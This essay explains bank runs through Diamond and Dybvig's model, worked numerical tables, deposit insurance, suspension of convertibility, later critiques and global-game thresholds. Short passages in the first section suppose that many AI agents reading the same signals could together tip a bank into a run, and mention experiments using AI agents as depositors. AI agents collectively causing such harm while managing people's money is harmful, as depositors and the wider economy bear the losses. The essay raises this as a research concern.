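# Bank runs as collective catastrophe from individually reasonable choices

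## What a bank run is, and why nobody has to want it

A bank run happens when many depositors withdraw their money at once, each partly because others are withdrawing or seem about to. Diamond and Dybvig (1983) observed in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, on which much of the later theory rests, that runs are a common feature of the worst financial crises. The best-known wave came in the Great Depression. *The laureates explained the central role of banks in financial crises* (2022), the Nobel Prize's popular account of that year's economics prize, reports that the number of banks in the United States halved in three years, in many cases because of runs, and that industrial production fell by 46 per cent between January 1930 and March 1933. Ben Bernanke, one of the winners, had found that factors tied directly to failing banks explained most of the fall in output. When a bank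 closes, its knowledge of its borrowers is lost, and other lenders need years to rebuild it.

Some banks that fail in a run are unsound, but a run can also destroy a bank that would otherwise have paid everybody in full. This can happen even if no depositor wishes the bank harm or misjudges her own interest.

### One depositor's decision

Suppose a woman keeps $1,000 in a small local bank. She does not need the money this month and has no complaint about how the bank lends. Then she hears that other customers are taking their money out.

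A depositor with $1,000 in a bank hears a rumour that it is in trouble. The bank pays depositors in the order they ask, until it has nothing left. If she withdraws today and the bank survives, she loses an hour and a little interest, but if she stays at home while others keep withdrawing, she may lose the whole $1,000. So she goes to the bank. Her withdrawal leaves less cash for the people behind her and adds to the withdrawals that the next depositor hears about.

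A depositor need not believe a rumour about her bank to join a run, because her decision depends on how many others she expects to withdraw. Diamond (2007), in *Banks and Liquidity Creation*, points out that a newspaper story about a bank's poor performance could start a run even if many readers knew it was inaccurate, since those readers may expect others to act on it.

The sociologist Robert Merton turned this into a parable in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). It is 1932 and the Last National Bank is flourishing. One Wednesday its president notices two dozen factory workers in front of the tellers, although their pay day is Saturday. A rumour is going round that the bank is insolvent. Other depositors see the queue, become anxious and join it, and by the end of the next day the bank is in fact insolvent. Merton contrasted this with astronomy, where predicting the return of Halley's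 comet has no effect on its orbit. The parable proves nothing about real banks, but it illustrates how an initially false belief can become true because people act on it.

### What the bank owns and what it owes

To see why a sound bank cannot simply pay everyone, it helps to look at a balance sheet, the list of what a bank owns and what it owes. Take an invented bank with 100 depositors, each of whom has put in $1,000. The bank therefore owes $100,000, and it owes it on demand, which means whenever a depositor asks. Its owners have put in another $10,000 of their own. Of the total of $110,000, the bank keeps $20,000 in cash and has lent out $90,000, which its borrowers will repay in a year. (Interest is left out of the figures.)

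The loans are good but illiquid, which means the bank can turn them into cash early only at a loss. *Multiple Equilibria* (Dybvig, 2022) gives the example of a loan to a developer with a half-completed shopping centre. The developer has put the money into the building and has no cash to hand back, and hardly anyone will pay much for half a shopping centre. Selling the loan to another lender is not much better, because the buyer knows that the bank has studied its loans closely and will suspect it of selling the worst ones. Suppose our bank gets 70 cents for each dollar of loans it sells today.

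On an ordinary day a few depositors need money and the cash covers them. The table shows what happens as the number grows.

| Depositors who withdraw | Loans the bank must sell | Loans it still has | Its debt to those who stay | What each of them gets in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | none | $90,000 | $80,000 | $1,000 |
| 43 | $32,857 | $57,143 | $57,000 | $1,000 |
| 60 | $57,143 | $32,857 | $40,000 | $821 |
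| 70 | $71,429 | $18,571 | $30,000 | $619 |
| 83 | $90,000 | none | $17,000 | nothing |

Up to the 43rd withdrawal, depositors who wait lose nothing. After that, each withdrawal is partly at the expense of those who have stayed. If all 100 depositors come on the same day, the bank raises $83,000, pays 83 of them and closes. The other 17 get nothing, and the owners lose their $10,000. Without any theft or default, the depositors and owners together lose $27,000, which is exactly the discount on the hurried sale of the loans.

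The damage can spread beyond the bank's customers. When a bank calls in its loans instead of selling them, the borrowers have to stop work on whatever they were building. Diamond and Dybvig regard this interruption of production as the main economic harm of runs.

Banks are set up this way because people do not know in advance when they will need their savings. Dybvig mentions an illness, a friend in trouble, and a classic car for sale down the street. Such needs rarely come to everybody on the same day, so a bank can promise each depositor quick access while it keeps most of the money in long loans. But a depositor cannot easily prove to a teller that she wants the money for a doctor and not out of fear, so the bank cannot pay only the people who need their money and turn away those who are just afraid.

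### Out of cash, or insolvent

A bank is solvent if its assets are worth more than its debts, provided it can hold those assets until they pay out. On the morning of the run our bank was solvent by $10,000, but it was short of cash. *Bank capital and liquidity* (Farag, Harland and Nixon, 2013) describes a liquidity problem as one in which a bank does not hold enough cash, or assets it can easily turn into cash, to repay its depositors and other creditors.

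Solvency depends on capital, the money that the owners have put in. Capital is a way of funding the bank, and Farag and colleagues warn against picturing it as a reserve that the bank has set aside. It can absorb losses before they reach anyone else. In the example, forced sales have cost the bank $9,857 by the time 43 depositors have withdrawn, and the owners bear all of it. One more withdrawal takes the loss above the owners' $10,000, so the shortage of cash has made the bank insolvent.

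Losses can also come before the run. If a fifth of the loans had gone bad before anybody queued, the bank would have $92,000 in good assets against $100,000 of deposits, and someone would have to take a loss however calm everyone stayed. A depositor who withdraws from such a bank cuts her losses at the expense of slower depositors. Diamond and Dybvig attribute this older account of runs to the economist Irving Fisher, writing in 1911, and contrast it with their own.

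A depositor who sees a queue usually cannot tell whether it is a panic run, on a bank that would have paid everyone had depositors stayed, or a run on a bank with bad assets. The difference matters for preventing failures. According to the lecture notes *Bank Runs and Failures*, insurance and emergency lending may be enough if banks fail for want of cash, but more capital and closer supervision are needed if they fail because of bad assets. The difference also matters for what runs can teach about disasters in general, because depositors' choices cause the disaster only in a panic run. In the other kind, the loss already exists and the run determines who bears it.

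### Why sensible choices add up to a bad result

Economists describe the depositors' situation in terms of equilibria. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which nobody would gain by changing their own choice while everyone else's stayed the same. Dybvig's example is two people who have arranged to meet in New York, in the days before mobile phones, but have not agreed where. If both go to Grand Central Station, neither has a reason to be anywhere else, and the same is true if both go to the Empire State Building. One situation can therefore have multiple equilibria, and the facts about the city do not determine which one occurs.

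The invented bank also has two equilibria, "all stay" and "all run", with the same loans and the same people in both. If only the few who need money withdraw, the woman with $1,000 gains nothing by joining them. If the other 99 all run, she gets nothing if she stays and has an 83% chance of being paid if she runs.

What holds each of them in place is strategic complementarity, the feature of a situation in which an act pays better the more others do it. The table shows it at work. With 43 withdrawals, leaving brings a depositor no more than staying; with 60 she saves $179 by being among those who left, and with 83 she saves everything. (In a run larger than that, the advantage shrinks somewhat, since some of the runners are also too late, but leaving remains the better choice.)

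Paying depositors in the order they arrive strengthens the incentive to withdraw early. In Diamond and Dybvig's description, what a depositor receives can depend on her place in line but not on who arrives after her. If the bank could count all the claims before dividing what it had, arriving early would bring no advantage and nobody would need to hurry. The bank cannot wait to do this because deposits are payable on demand.

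"All run" is also a coordination failure, meaning an equilibrium that is worse for everyone than another one available to them. Even the 83 whom the bank pays are worse off, because they receive the $1,000 they would have had anyway and give up the interest. Everyone else loses more. All 100 would have preferred the outcome in which all stayed, but none of them could bring it about alone. *Bank runs aren't madness* (Chicago Booth Review, 2015) quotes a 2009 speech by Bernanke, who was chairman of the US central bank during the 2008 crisis. He said that panics may in a sense be collectively irrational, yet a panic "may be entirely rational at the individual level".

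Runs also happen outside traditional banks. *Financial Intermediaries and Financial Crises* (Diamond, 2022) argues that short-term debt creates the risk of a run wherever it funds long-term, illiquid assets. It counts as runs the withdrawals from money market funds in 2008 and March 2020, the collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers, and the collapse of the cryptocurrencies Terra and LUNA in 2022. A run brought down Lehman even though it did not have to pay its investors cash on demand.

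### Deposit insurance

Most countries now guard against runs with deposit insurance, a public guarantee that depositors will get their money even if the bank cannot pay. An insured depositor who hears about a queue has no reason to join it, since she gets her money whatever the others do. Insured depositors therefore stay at home, no queue forms, and in theory the insurer never has to pay. Olin Blog's *Reflections on the Diamond-Dybvig Model of Bank Runs* describes this as removing the bad equilibrium and leaving only the good one. The insurer is normally a government, because a government can raise taxes to cover a large loss, whereas a private insurer might fail in a general run.

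Deposit insurance lets banks take larger risks without alarming depositors, who have little reason to care what a bank does with money they cannot lose. Partly for this reason, governments combine insurance with supervision.

Many deposit insurance schemes also have a limit, and the part of a deposit above the limit is an uninsured deposit. Its owner has the same reason to run as if there were no insurance. Dybvig insists that only complete insurance removes the incentive to run, and he cites the failure of Continental Illinois, a large American bank. Many uninsured depositors ran, and the regulators then covered most of the deposits anyway, so he says they paid for full insurance but got only part of the benefit.

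Deposit insurance helps prevent panic runs by changing what depositors get if they leave their money in the bank. They don't have to become kinder or better informed, because the same self-interest that led them to withdraw their money now makes them willing to leave it there. This is another reason to think that incentives cause panic runs, rather than the character of the people who take part.

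### Must a catastrophe have an author?

A panic run suggests that a catastrophe may happen without anyone wanting it or accepting it for the sake of something else. Each depositor is trying to keep her own savings safe. She doesn't aim at the bank's failure, which usually works against her. Someone can start a run on purpose, for example a rival who spreads a rumour, and a careless bank may have helped bring one on. The question is whether someone must aim at a catastrophe for it to happen and, if not, how often and under what conditions it happens without that.

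Bank runs are relevant to researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence because they show that a disaster can happen without anyone seeking it. Some accounts of AI disaster assume a system that consistently pursues one goal at human expense, so they depend heavily on whether AI systems will have such goals. People and firms are beginning to use AI agents, which can take actions such as moving money on someone's behalf. If many of these agents read the same signals, and perhaps run on the same underlying models, they could conceivably tip a bank or some other system into an outcome that none of them was built to seek.

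Whether depositors would run on a sound bank is partly an empirical question, and the evidence is of very different kinds. Economic theory can show that a sound bank may fall to a run, and under which assumptions, but not how often real banks do. The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 is documented well enough to follow the sequence of events. But it is only one case, and banks that fail tend to have real weaknesses, so it is hard to tell how much the panic added. Records of many failures over many years are better for separating weak banks from unlucky ones, though they contain little about what depositors believed at the time.

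In a laboratory, the experimenter decides how sound the bank is, so if participants run on a sound one, bad loans cannot be the explanation. The drawback is that the setting is artificial and the stakes are small. Experiments that use AI agents as depositors have the same strength and drawback, and their results hold for the models tested, which newer ones soon replace. Other experiments measure how far AI agents make the same choice when they face the same situation. A run would require such similar choices, but they do not amount to a run. Observing agents that already handle real deposits avoids the artificial setting, but the observer cannot control what else is going on. The last step, from banks to AI catastrophe, is an argument by analogy, and it is only convincing where the other system shares the features that made the bank fragile, above all a growing penalty for being the one who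 waits.

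## Theory: how a sound bank can be run to failure

The standard model of a panic run comes from Diamond and Dybvig. Their bank's only investment is certain to pay. Dybvig calls this "a feature, not a bug", because everybody knows that a bank with risky assets can fail. If a bank with safe assets can also fail, the explanation must lie in what the bank has promised its depositors and what they expect of each other.

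### Three dates and one investment

The model has three dates, 0, 1 and 2. At date 0 everyone has one dollar and can put it into the same investment. The dollar grows to R dollars by date 2, where R is greater than 1, but anyone who takes it out at date 1 gets only the dollar back. People can also keep the dollar at home, where it stays one dollar.

At date 1 each person finds out whether she needs her money immediately. A fraction t do, and money at date 2 is useless to them. Economists call these people impatient and the rest patient, although they differ in circumstances, not temperament. Because nobody else can observe the need, people cannot buy insurance against it as they could against a hurricane, a comparison Diamond makes.

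Without a bank, impatient people end up with one dollar and patient people with R dollars. Trading with each other does not help them, because a claim on R dollars at date 2 sells for one dollar at date 1, the same terms the investment already offers.

Diamond's numerical version has 100 people, of whom 25 will need their money early, and R = 2. Someone who invests a dollar herself has a one-in-four chance of ending up with 1 and a three-in-four chance of ending up with 2. If she deposits the dollar in a bank instead, she gets 1.28 at date 1 or 1.813 at date 2. The deposit pays less on average, 1.68 against 1.75, but most people would give up something in the good case to have more in the bad one. Diamond represents this preference with the utility function 1 − 1/c, where c is the amount received and an extra dollar matters more to someone who has little. The deposit then has an expected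 utility of 0.391, compared with 0.375 for the investment.

The bank can pay 1.28 at date 1, when the investment yields only 1 per dollar, because few people withdraw early. Twenty-five payments of 1.28 take 32 dollars out of the investment. The remaining 68 dollars double to 136, which gives each of the 75 patient depositors 1.813. In effect, the patient subsidise the impatient, and everyone agrees to this at date 0 because nobody yet knows whether she will be patient or impatient.

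The figure of 1.28 is the one that gives depositors the highest expected utility. Every dollar that the bank pays early costs R dollars later, so the best early payment r₁ and late payment r₂ are those at which a little more money early is worth R times as much as a little more money late. With Diamond's utility function this means r₂ = √R × r₁. Combining it with what the bank can afford, r₂ = (1 − t r₁)R / (1 − t), gives

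r₁ = √R / (1 − t + t√R) = 1.28.

Here an investor who cashes out early loses the growth but none of her original dollar. Real loans often lose value in a hurried sale, which makes a bank more useful. Diamond considers an investment that returns only half a dollar at date 1, alongside a safe one that keeps its value. A person investing alone who wants to have 0.90 available at date 1 must put so much in the safe asset that she gets only 1.20 if she waits. A bank paying 0.90 early could pay 2.07 late, because it knows only a quarter of its depositors will withdraw early and can hold cash for just those.

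### Two equilibria in the same bank

Let f be the share of depositors who withdraw at date 1. Paying them takes f r₁ out of every dollar the bank has invested. The rest grows by the factor R, and the depositors who waited divide it:

late payment = (1 − f r₁)R / (1 − f).

For Diamond's bank this gives the following amounts.

| Withdrawals at date 1 | Dollars taken out | Dollars left to grow | Their value at date 2 | What each person who waited gets |
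|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 32.00 | 68.00 | 136.00 | 1.813 |
| 40 | 51.20 | 48.80 | 97.60 | 1.627 |
| 56 | 71.68 | 28.32 | 56.64 | 1.287 |
| 57 | 72.96 | 27.04 | 54.08 | 1.258 |
| 70 | 89.60 | 10.40 | 20.80 | 0.693 |
| 78 | 99.84 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.015 |

The tipping point is the share of withdrawals at which the late payment has fallen to the level of the early one. Setting (1 − f r₁)R / (1 − f) equal to r₁ and multiplying out gives R − f r₁R = r₁ − f r₁, and so

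tipping point = (R − r₁) / (r₁(R − 1)) = 0.72 / 1.28 = 56.25%.

A patient depositor still does slightly better to wait if 56 others withdraw, but does better to leave if 57 do. Since 25 people withdraw in any case, 32 of the 75 patient depositors would have to run before it made sense for another to follow.

The bank has two equilibria. In the first, only impatient depositors withdraw early. An impatient depositor has no use for money at date 2, so she would not gain by waiting. A patient depositor gets 1.813 by waiting and would get 1.28 by withdrawing early, so she has no reason to switch either.

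Now suppose everyone withdraws. If one patient depositor leaves her money in, the other 99 are owed 126.72 dollars. The bank can raise only 100, all of which goes to them, and she gets nothing. If she joins the queue, she has a 78% chance of receiving 1.28 dollars. Nobody gains by being the only one to wait, so a run is also an equilibrium.

In the full run, 78 people receive 1.28 dollars each, the next gets the remaining 16 cents, and 21 get nothing. The bank pays out 100 dollars in total, instead of the 168 it would have paid without the run, because the investment had no time to grow. Diamond and Dybvig point out that a run leaves depositors worse off than if they had never had a bank. On her own, each depositor would have been certain of one dollar if she needed it early and two if she did not. In the run she gets one dollar on average, with a 21 percent chance of getting nothing.

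A full run is an equilibrium whenever r₁ is above 1, not only at 1.28, because depositors' claims at date 1 then add up to more than the bank can raise. At r₁ = 1 the run equilibrium disappears, but the deposit then offers nothing that the investment does not. Shell and Zhang (2019), in *The Diamond-Dybvig Revolution*, also found an upper limit on r₁ for avoiding a run, R / (1 − t + tR), which is 1.6 for Diamond's bank. Above it, a patient depositor withdraws even if she expects every other patient depositor to stay, so a run is the only equilibrium. Between 1 and 1.6, the bank can either suffer a run or avoid one.

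### In what sense the runner is reasonable

If a patient depositor expects everyone else to withdraw, she is right to withdraw too, because withdrawing can't leave her with less than staying would and will probably leave her with more. But no fact about the bank's investment supports her expectation, which turns out to be correct only because enough people share it.

A patient depositor's best choice depends on what the others do. If the other patient depositors stay, withdrawing costs her 53 cents. Overfishing is different, because each boat may gain by catching more however much the others catch. A good reason to expect the other patient depositors to stay is enough for her to stay too.

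The model leaves open where expectations come from, and almost anything that depositors all notice could change them. Dybvig admits that it is "a little unsatisfying" to assume that people somehow know which equilibrium the others have in mind. He suggests a weaker assumption, rationalizability, under which each person only needs a reasonable idea of what others might do, given that those others are reasonable too. More outcomes would then be possible, and some might look more like real runs.

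### Closing the counter

Suppose the bank announces that it will pay the first 25 people at date 1 and nobody else until date 2. Economists call this suspension of convertibility. Now 68 dollars stay invested however long the queue is, and everyone who waits receives 1.813 dollars at date 2. A patient depositor is therefore better off waiting, whatever she expects the others to do, so only the impatient withdraw at date 1 and the bank never has to turn anyone away.

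This bank could set the limit anywhere from 25 to 56, because Diamond and Dybvig's proof allows any limit from the share of depositors in need up to the tipping point. They compare suspension with bankruptcy law, which protects a firm that is viable but short of cash from creditors who all want their money at once.

Suspending withdrawals works only if depositors believe that the bank will do it at the right moment. Dybvig now thinks it is a poor way to prevent runs, since people who expect the bank to close may rush to withdraw first. Unlike the patient depositors in the model, real depositors have a reason to rush, because someone who can wait today may need her money next week.

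A more basic difficulty is that when the bank does not know how many people will be in need, no limit on payments can both cover all of them and remove the reason to run. Suppose the number is 25 in some years and 60 in others, and the bank can't tell which kind of year it is while it is paying. If it stops after 56 payments of 1.28, four people in need go without in a year with 60. If it stops after 60, those who wait may be left with 1.16 each, so a patient depositor who fears a run has a reason to join it.

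The bank also has trouble setting the size of the early payment. By Diamond's formula, the best payment is 1.28 when 25 people are in need and 1.13 when 60 are, but the bank has to pay its first customer before it knows how many there will be. If it changed the amount as the queue grew, people with the same need would get different sums depending on where they stood. If it kept the amount fixed, those who waited would bear the whole difference between years of low and high need. Diamond and Dybvig prove on these grounds that no bank paying people in order of arrival can achieve the best possible sharing of risk when need is uncertain. Suspension can still stop runs, but it sometimes turns away people who need their money.

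### Insurance that nobody has to claim

With deposit insurance, the government guarantees the promised payments, 1.28 early and 1.813 late, and the bank turns nobody away. If all 100 depositors came at date 1, the bank would owe them 128 dollars but could raise only 100. The government would cover the difference by taxing the people who withdrew.

Diamond and Dybvig design the tax so that its rate depends on how many people withdraw. If more withdraw than could be in need, the tax cuts each early payment to 1. If one patient depositor stays while the other 99 run, the runners keep 99 dollars between them, and the dollar still invested for her grows to 2. She does better than they do even in this extreme case, so neither she nor any other patient depositor has a reason to run. If the number in need is known in advance, no run starts and the government never collects the tax. If the number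 is uncertain, the government may have to collect it. In a year when 60 people are in need, for example, the tax takes about 15 cents from each payment of 1.28, which brings the payment down to the right amount.

In this model, a central bank could achieve the same result as deposit insurance by lending freely to the bank. Diamond and Dybvig consider such lending less dependable once assets are risky, because insurance commits the government in advance. A central bank that rescues every bank encourages recklessness, but if it might refuse, depositors can't be sure of a rescue.

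The economist Neil Wallace questioned whether the comparison between bank and government was fair. His *Communication Barriers in the Diamond-Dybvig Model* (1987) derived the rule of paying in order of arrival from obstacles to communication that he thought the model already implied. The economist George Selgin develops the criticism in a two-part essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation. In the model, the government counts all withdrawals before it sets its tax. Selgin argues that if the government can do this, a bank could also count first and adjust its payments, which would make insurance unnecessary. If neither can, he argues, the insurance scheme does not work.

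Diamond and Dybvig had explained the difference by noting that a government can tax people after they have left with their money, while a bank cannot take a withdrawal back. This is true of actual governments, but in the model the impatient spend their money at once, which leaves little to tax. The objection therefore damages the claim that insurance gives the best possible result when need is uncertain. It matters less in the simpler case, where the tax is only a threat, although depositors must still believe that the government could carry it out.

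A model with riskless assets cannot include the larger risks that deposit insurance lets banks take. According to an editor's note in the Minneapolis Fed's *Quarterly Review* (2000), about 1,000 American banks and about 1,000 savings and loan associations failed shortly after the 1983 paper appeared. The note cites these failures, which cost taxpayers roughly $150 billion, as an example of how expensive such risk-taking can be.

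### Would a better contract remove the run?

The bank in the model pays depositors a fixed sum on demand until its money runs out. Several economists have asked whether runs come from banking itself or only from this contract. Green (1996), in *Implementing Efficient Allocations in a Model of Financial Intermediation*, showed that a bank that doesn't have to pay depositors in order of arrival could offer terms under which it is best for each depositor to be truthful about her need, whatever the others do. A bank that must pay people as they arrive is a harder case, but Green and Lin, in *Diamond and Dybvig's Classic Theory of Financial Intermediation*, found that with a limited number of depositors, even this bank can achieve the best available outcome without also having a run equilibrium.

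In their scheme, everyone contacts the bank at date 1 and reports whether she is patient or impatient, and the bank adjusts each payment to the reports it has received so far. Each depositor can also see a clock, so she knows roughly where she is in line. The last depositor doesn't have to worry about withdrawals after hers, and whatever is still invested will grow, so if she is patient she reports it truthfully. The depositor just before her can work this out and does the same, and the reasoning continues back to the first person in line.

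Peck and Shell (2003), in *Equilibrium Bank Runs*, assumed that depositors have no clock to tell them their place in line, and let impatient people value money differently from patient ones. These changes made runs possible again, even under the best contract. Their smallest example has two depositors with 3 units each, an even chance that either is in need, and R = 1.05. The best contract pays 3.1481 to the first person who withdraws and 2.8519 to the second. A patient depositor who expects the other to withdraw can wait and receive 2.9945, or withdraw and have an even chance of 3.1481 or 2.8519, which averages 3. Withdrawing is slightly better even for someone who dislikes risk, so both run. Early payments of 3.1463 and 2.8537 would prevent the run, but they leave depositors a little worse off on average when no run occurs.

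Peck and Shell obtained the same kind of result with 300 depositors, and in another example where everyone must report to the bank. Still, runs appear in this work only under particular conditions. In *Bank panics and scale economies*, Andolfatto and Nosal (2017) call it "surprisingly difficult" to produce panics in such models once banks have reasonable freedom over their contracts. *Shadow Bank Runs* attributes the run in the first part of the 1983 paper entirely to a contract that was not the best available. In their survey *On the Fundamental Reasons for Bank Fragility*, Ennis and Keister (2010) write that researchers in many later articles look for the source of fragility in the combination of payment in order of arrival and uncertainty about how many people need money.

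So the theory establishes that a sound bank offering ordinary demand deposits, the kind most people have, can fail in a run. It does not establish that every conceivable bank is fragile. Peck and Shell acknowledge that nobody seems to use the elaborate contracts in practice, and the Minneapolis Fed note therefore urges economists to find out why the simple contract persists.

### Would anyone deposit?

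If people knew that a run was coming, they would keep their money out of the bank, and there would be no deposits to withdraw. Peck and Shell credit this objection to Postlewaite and Vives (1987). A run that everyone foresees with certainty is therefore an equilibrium only among people who have already deposited.

Diamond and Dybvig answered that people will still deposit if a run is possible but unlikely. In later work, including a 1998 article by Cooper and Ross, the run depends on what economists call a sunspot, a random event that everyone observes but that has no effect on the bank's assets. People deposit knowing there is some chance of a run, and the bank designs its contract with that chance in mind.

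The highest chance of a run that a bank should accept depends on the example. In the two-person case, Peck and Shell calculate that the bank should accept the risk if the probability is below 0.88%, and switch to the run-proof contract if it is higher. Shell and Zhang return to the simple deposit, with 30% of people in need and R = 2. If runs were impossible, the best early payment would be 1.227. With a 1.07% chance of a run, it falls to 1.192, still above the run-proof payment of 1. They compare the depositor to a pedestrian who crosses the street even though it is not perfectly safe.

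These answers depend on how bad it is to lose everything. Under Diamond's utility function, losing everything is infinitely bad, so a depositor facing any chance of it would keep some of her money outside the bank. Shell and Zhang changed the function to make the loss finite. The reply to the objection therefore holds for people who deposit only part of their wealth or who could survive losing it. In the published examples, it holds for risks of around one in a hundred.

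### What banks promised in practice

More broadly, Selgin complains that the bank in the model does not resemble real ones. It has no shareholders, so the patient depositors bear any loss. He cites Kevin Dowd, who showed that the run disappears if outside investors put in capital of at least r₁ − 1 for each dollar deposited. Diamond's bank would need 28 dollars of capital for its 100 dollars of deposits. It could then raise 128 dollars at date 1 and pay every depositor.

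That is a lot of capital, and the bank needs more if early sales lose money. The hypothetical bank whose loans fetch 70 cents on the dollar would need about $34,000 from its owners, instead of $10,000, to pay every depositor on the same day. Dowd notes that smaller amounts may be enough to prevent runs, and that a bank has to weigh the reassurance capital provides against its cost.

Suspension may do less harm when people can still pay with their deposits. In the model, the bank is the only source of goods, so suspension leaves impatient depositors with nothing. Selgin notes that in earlier American panics banks stopped handing out cash but kept processing cheques, so customers could keep shopping as long as merchants accepted them. The bank holiday of 1933 closed the banks altogether and did more harm. He adds that laws have often forbidden contracts that let a bank suspend payment, so some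 of the fragility may come from regulation. Diamond and Dybvig partly agree, citing the view of the historians Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz that the newly founded US central bank may have made the runs of the 1930s worse by preventing suspension. But they also quote the historians' finding that people who lived through suspensions thought them a poor solution.

According to the first part of Selgin's Cato Institute essay, even the cases that Diamond and Dybvig used to introduce their paper were not plain panics. All three institutions they mentioned had been in trouble in 1982. One had made many bad loans, and a second had lost money through its dealings with the first. The third, Hartford Federal Savings and Loan, suffered a run after a newspaper correctly reported its record loss of $7.3 million, and insured depositors joined the run.

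Selgin also calls the theory untestable, because if any random event can set off a run, the theory fits a country with frequent panics as well as it fits one like Canada, which had none in the 1930s. This is a fair criticism of the model as an explanation of banking history, though not of the proof. Dybvig concedes that actual runs do not look much like the model's simple equilibria.

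## Theory: what sets off the run, and what shared signals change

In Diamond and Dybvig's model, the same bank can either suffer a run or avoid one, and nothing in the model determines which happens or how often. Goldstein and Pauzner (2005) point out in *Demand-Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs* that without knowing how likely a run is, nobody can tell whether the higher early payment that exposes a bank to runs is worth offering.

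Later theory attributes runs either to some outside event or to the bank's condition. In both cases, much depends on whether depositors see the same thing and know that they do. The same question arises for AI agents that draw on the same data.

### An event that everybody notices

Diamond and Dybvig suggested that which of the two outcomes occurs might depend on something all depositors can observe, such as a bad earnings report, a run at another bank, a gloomy government forecast "or even sunspots". In *Private sunspots in games of coordinated attack*, Mitkov (2025) traces the idea to a 1983 article by the economists Cass and Shell. In a sunspot equilibrium, each person reacts to an irrelevant event only because she expects the others to react.

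Suppose the 100 depositors in Diamond's bank have come to expect a run whenever the local football team loses. After a loss, a patient depositor expects the other 99 to try to withdraw, so she does too. After a win, she expects only the impatient depositors to withdraw, so she waits. Because the others act on the result, no depositor gains by ignoring it.

The score matters because it is a public signal, information that everyone sees and knows the others see. A private signal is information that only one party holds. If the score were private, a defeat would give the one depositor who heard it no reason to run.

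Sunspots explain how a run can start, but they do not help much in predicting one. If depositors run whenever a team loses, the reasoning is the same whether the team loses one match in ten or one in a hundred. Mitkov proves for a family of such games that the probability of a run can take any value within a range. He also notes that the approach does not explain why runs should be more common when banks are in poor condition.

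His own solution is to let each person see the sunspot with a tiny private error and to add a government that defends the bank. Suppose that joining a run costs 0.2 and brings a gain only if at least half of the depositors join. A depositor with a borderline reading thinks every share of depositors joining is equally likely, so she sees a 50% chance that enough will join and runs only if the gain is at least 0.4. The government defends the bank more strongly when it thinks a run is more likely, which reduces the gain. If the gain is 1 minus the probability of a run, that probability must be 60%, because the borderline depositor would stay if it were higher and run if it were lower. This gives a single probability, but only if depositors react to the sunspot.

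### A small private error

Most economists who want a definite prediction use a global game instead. In this coordination game, each player sees the fundamentals with a small private error. The fundamentals are the facts about a bank's assets and earnings, apart from depositors' beliefs about each other. Carlsson and van Damme developed the method in 1993, and Morris and Shin applied it to currency attacks in 1998. They found that even a very small private error may leave only one equilibrium.

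Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, provide a version with simple numbers, which they built so that AI investors could play it. A mutual fund has 50 investors with one share each. Thirty are active and must decide today whether to redeem their share, which means to hand it back for cash. The other 20 never redeem. An investor who redeems gets 1. Money that stays in the fund grows by a factor of 2θ, where θ measures the fundamentals and lies between 0 and 1. Selling assets early is expensive, so the fund has to sell 1.25 of assets for every 1 it pays out. If W investors redeem, each one who stays receives

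(50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W) × 2θ.

The table shows what an active investor gets by staying, at three levels of the fundamentals.

| Other investors who redeem | θ = 0.45 | θ = 0.55 | θ = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.60 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 1.03 | 1.50 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 1.33 |
| 29 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 1.05 |

Suppose first that everyone knows θ exactly. If θ is below 0.50, an investor should redeem even if nobody else does, because 2θ is less than 1. If θ is above 0.764 (the paper's figure is 0.77), she should stay even if all 29 other active investors redeem, because 13.75/21 × 2θ is more than 1. Between these values, both "all stay" and "all redeem" are equilibria. At θ = 0.55, for example, she does better to stay if up to 13 others redeem and better to leave if 14 or more do.

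Now suppose that each investor sees θ with a small error of her own and does not know what the others have seen. Imagine that everyone redeems if her reading is below some cutoff, and consider an investor whose reading is exactly at the cutoff. Hers is as likely to be the lowest of the 30 readings as the highest, or anything in between. So the number of others who redeem is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or any other number up to 29. The fraction (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W), added up over these 30 possibilities, comes to 26.23, an average of 0.874. She is indifferent between staying and redeeming when 0.874 × 2θ equals 1, which gives

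θ* = 30 / (2 × 26.23) = 0.572.

No other cutoff works, because reasoning from either end leads to 0.572. Everyone with a reading below 0.50 redeems, so an investor who reads exactly 0.50 expects about half of the others to redeem. Staying would bring her about 0.87 at best, so she redeems too. This gives people with slightly higher readings a reason to redeem, and so on up to 0.572. At the other end, an investor who reads 0.764 expects about 1.34 from staying even if everyone with a lower reading leaves, so she stays. This reassures people with slightly lower readings, who stay as well, and so on down to 0.572.

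Both chains need a starting point, a state of the fundamentals so bad or so good that a depositor's best choice doesn't depend on what others do. Diamond's bank has neither state because its investment is riskless, so private errors alone would not determine the outcome there.

When θ is between 0.50 and 0.572, the fund is in a panic zone, where investors redeem only because they fear that others will. At a θ of 0.55, each investor would receive 1.10 if all stayed. Instead, all 30 active investors redeem and get 1.00 each, leaving the 20 who never redeem with 0.69 each. The zone widens as assets become harder to sell. It ends at 0.513 if the fund has to sell 1.05 of assets to raise 1, and at 0.607 if it has to sell 1.35.

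Goldstein and Pauzner obtained the same kind of result for bank deposits. In their model, the fundamentals determine how likely the bank's investment is to succeed. Depositors run if the fundamentals are below a threshold and stay if they are above it. Earlier proofs had assumed that running becomes steadily more attractive as more people run. This is not quite true of a bank, since some people in a very large run arrive too late to get their money, so they needed a new proof.

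They stress that these runs are still panics. Poor fundamentals lead depositors to expect a run, and that expectation leads them to withdraw from a bank that could have survived if they had stayed. So runs can still be panics even if they mostly follow bad news. Because the theory links runs to fundamentals, evidence could also show it to be wrong. This partly answers Selgin's complaint that the theory is untestable, although a researcher would need some measure of the fundamentals that depositors saw.

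In the model, the probability of a run also depends on how much the bank promises to pay people who withdraw early. If that payment is no higher than what the investment would fetch if sold early, runs happen only when selling is better anyway. If the payment is higher, the bank will sometimes fail in a panic. Goldstein and Pauzner conclude that banks can still be worth having, as long as it is usually efficient to hold investments until they pay out. But the best contract has to offer less protection to people who need their money early than it otherwise could.

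### What a public signal brings back

The single threshold depends on each investor having information that the others lack. If investors also see an accurate enough public signal, both outcomes become possible again.

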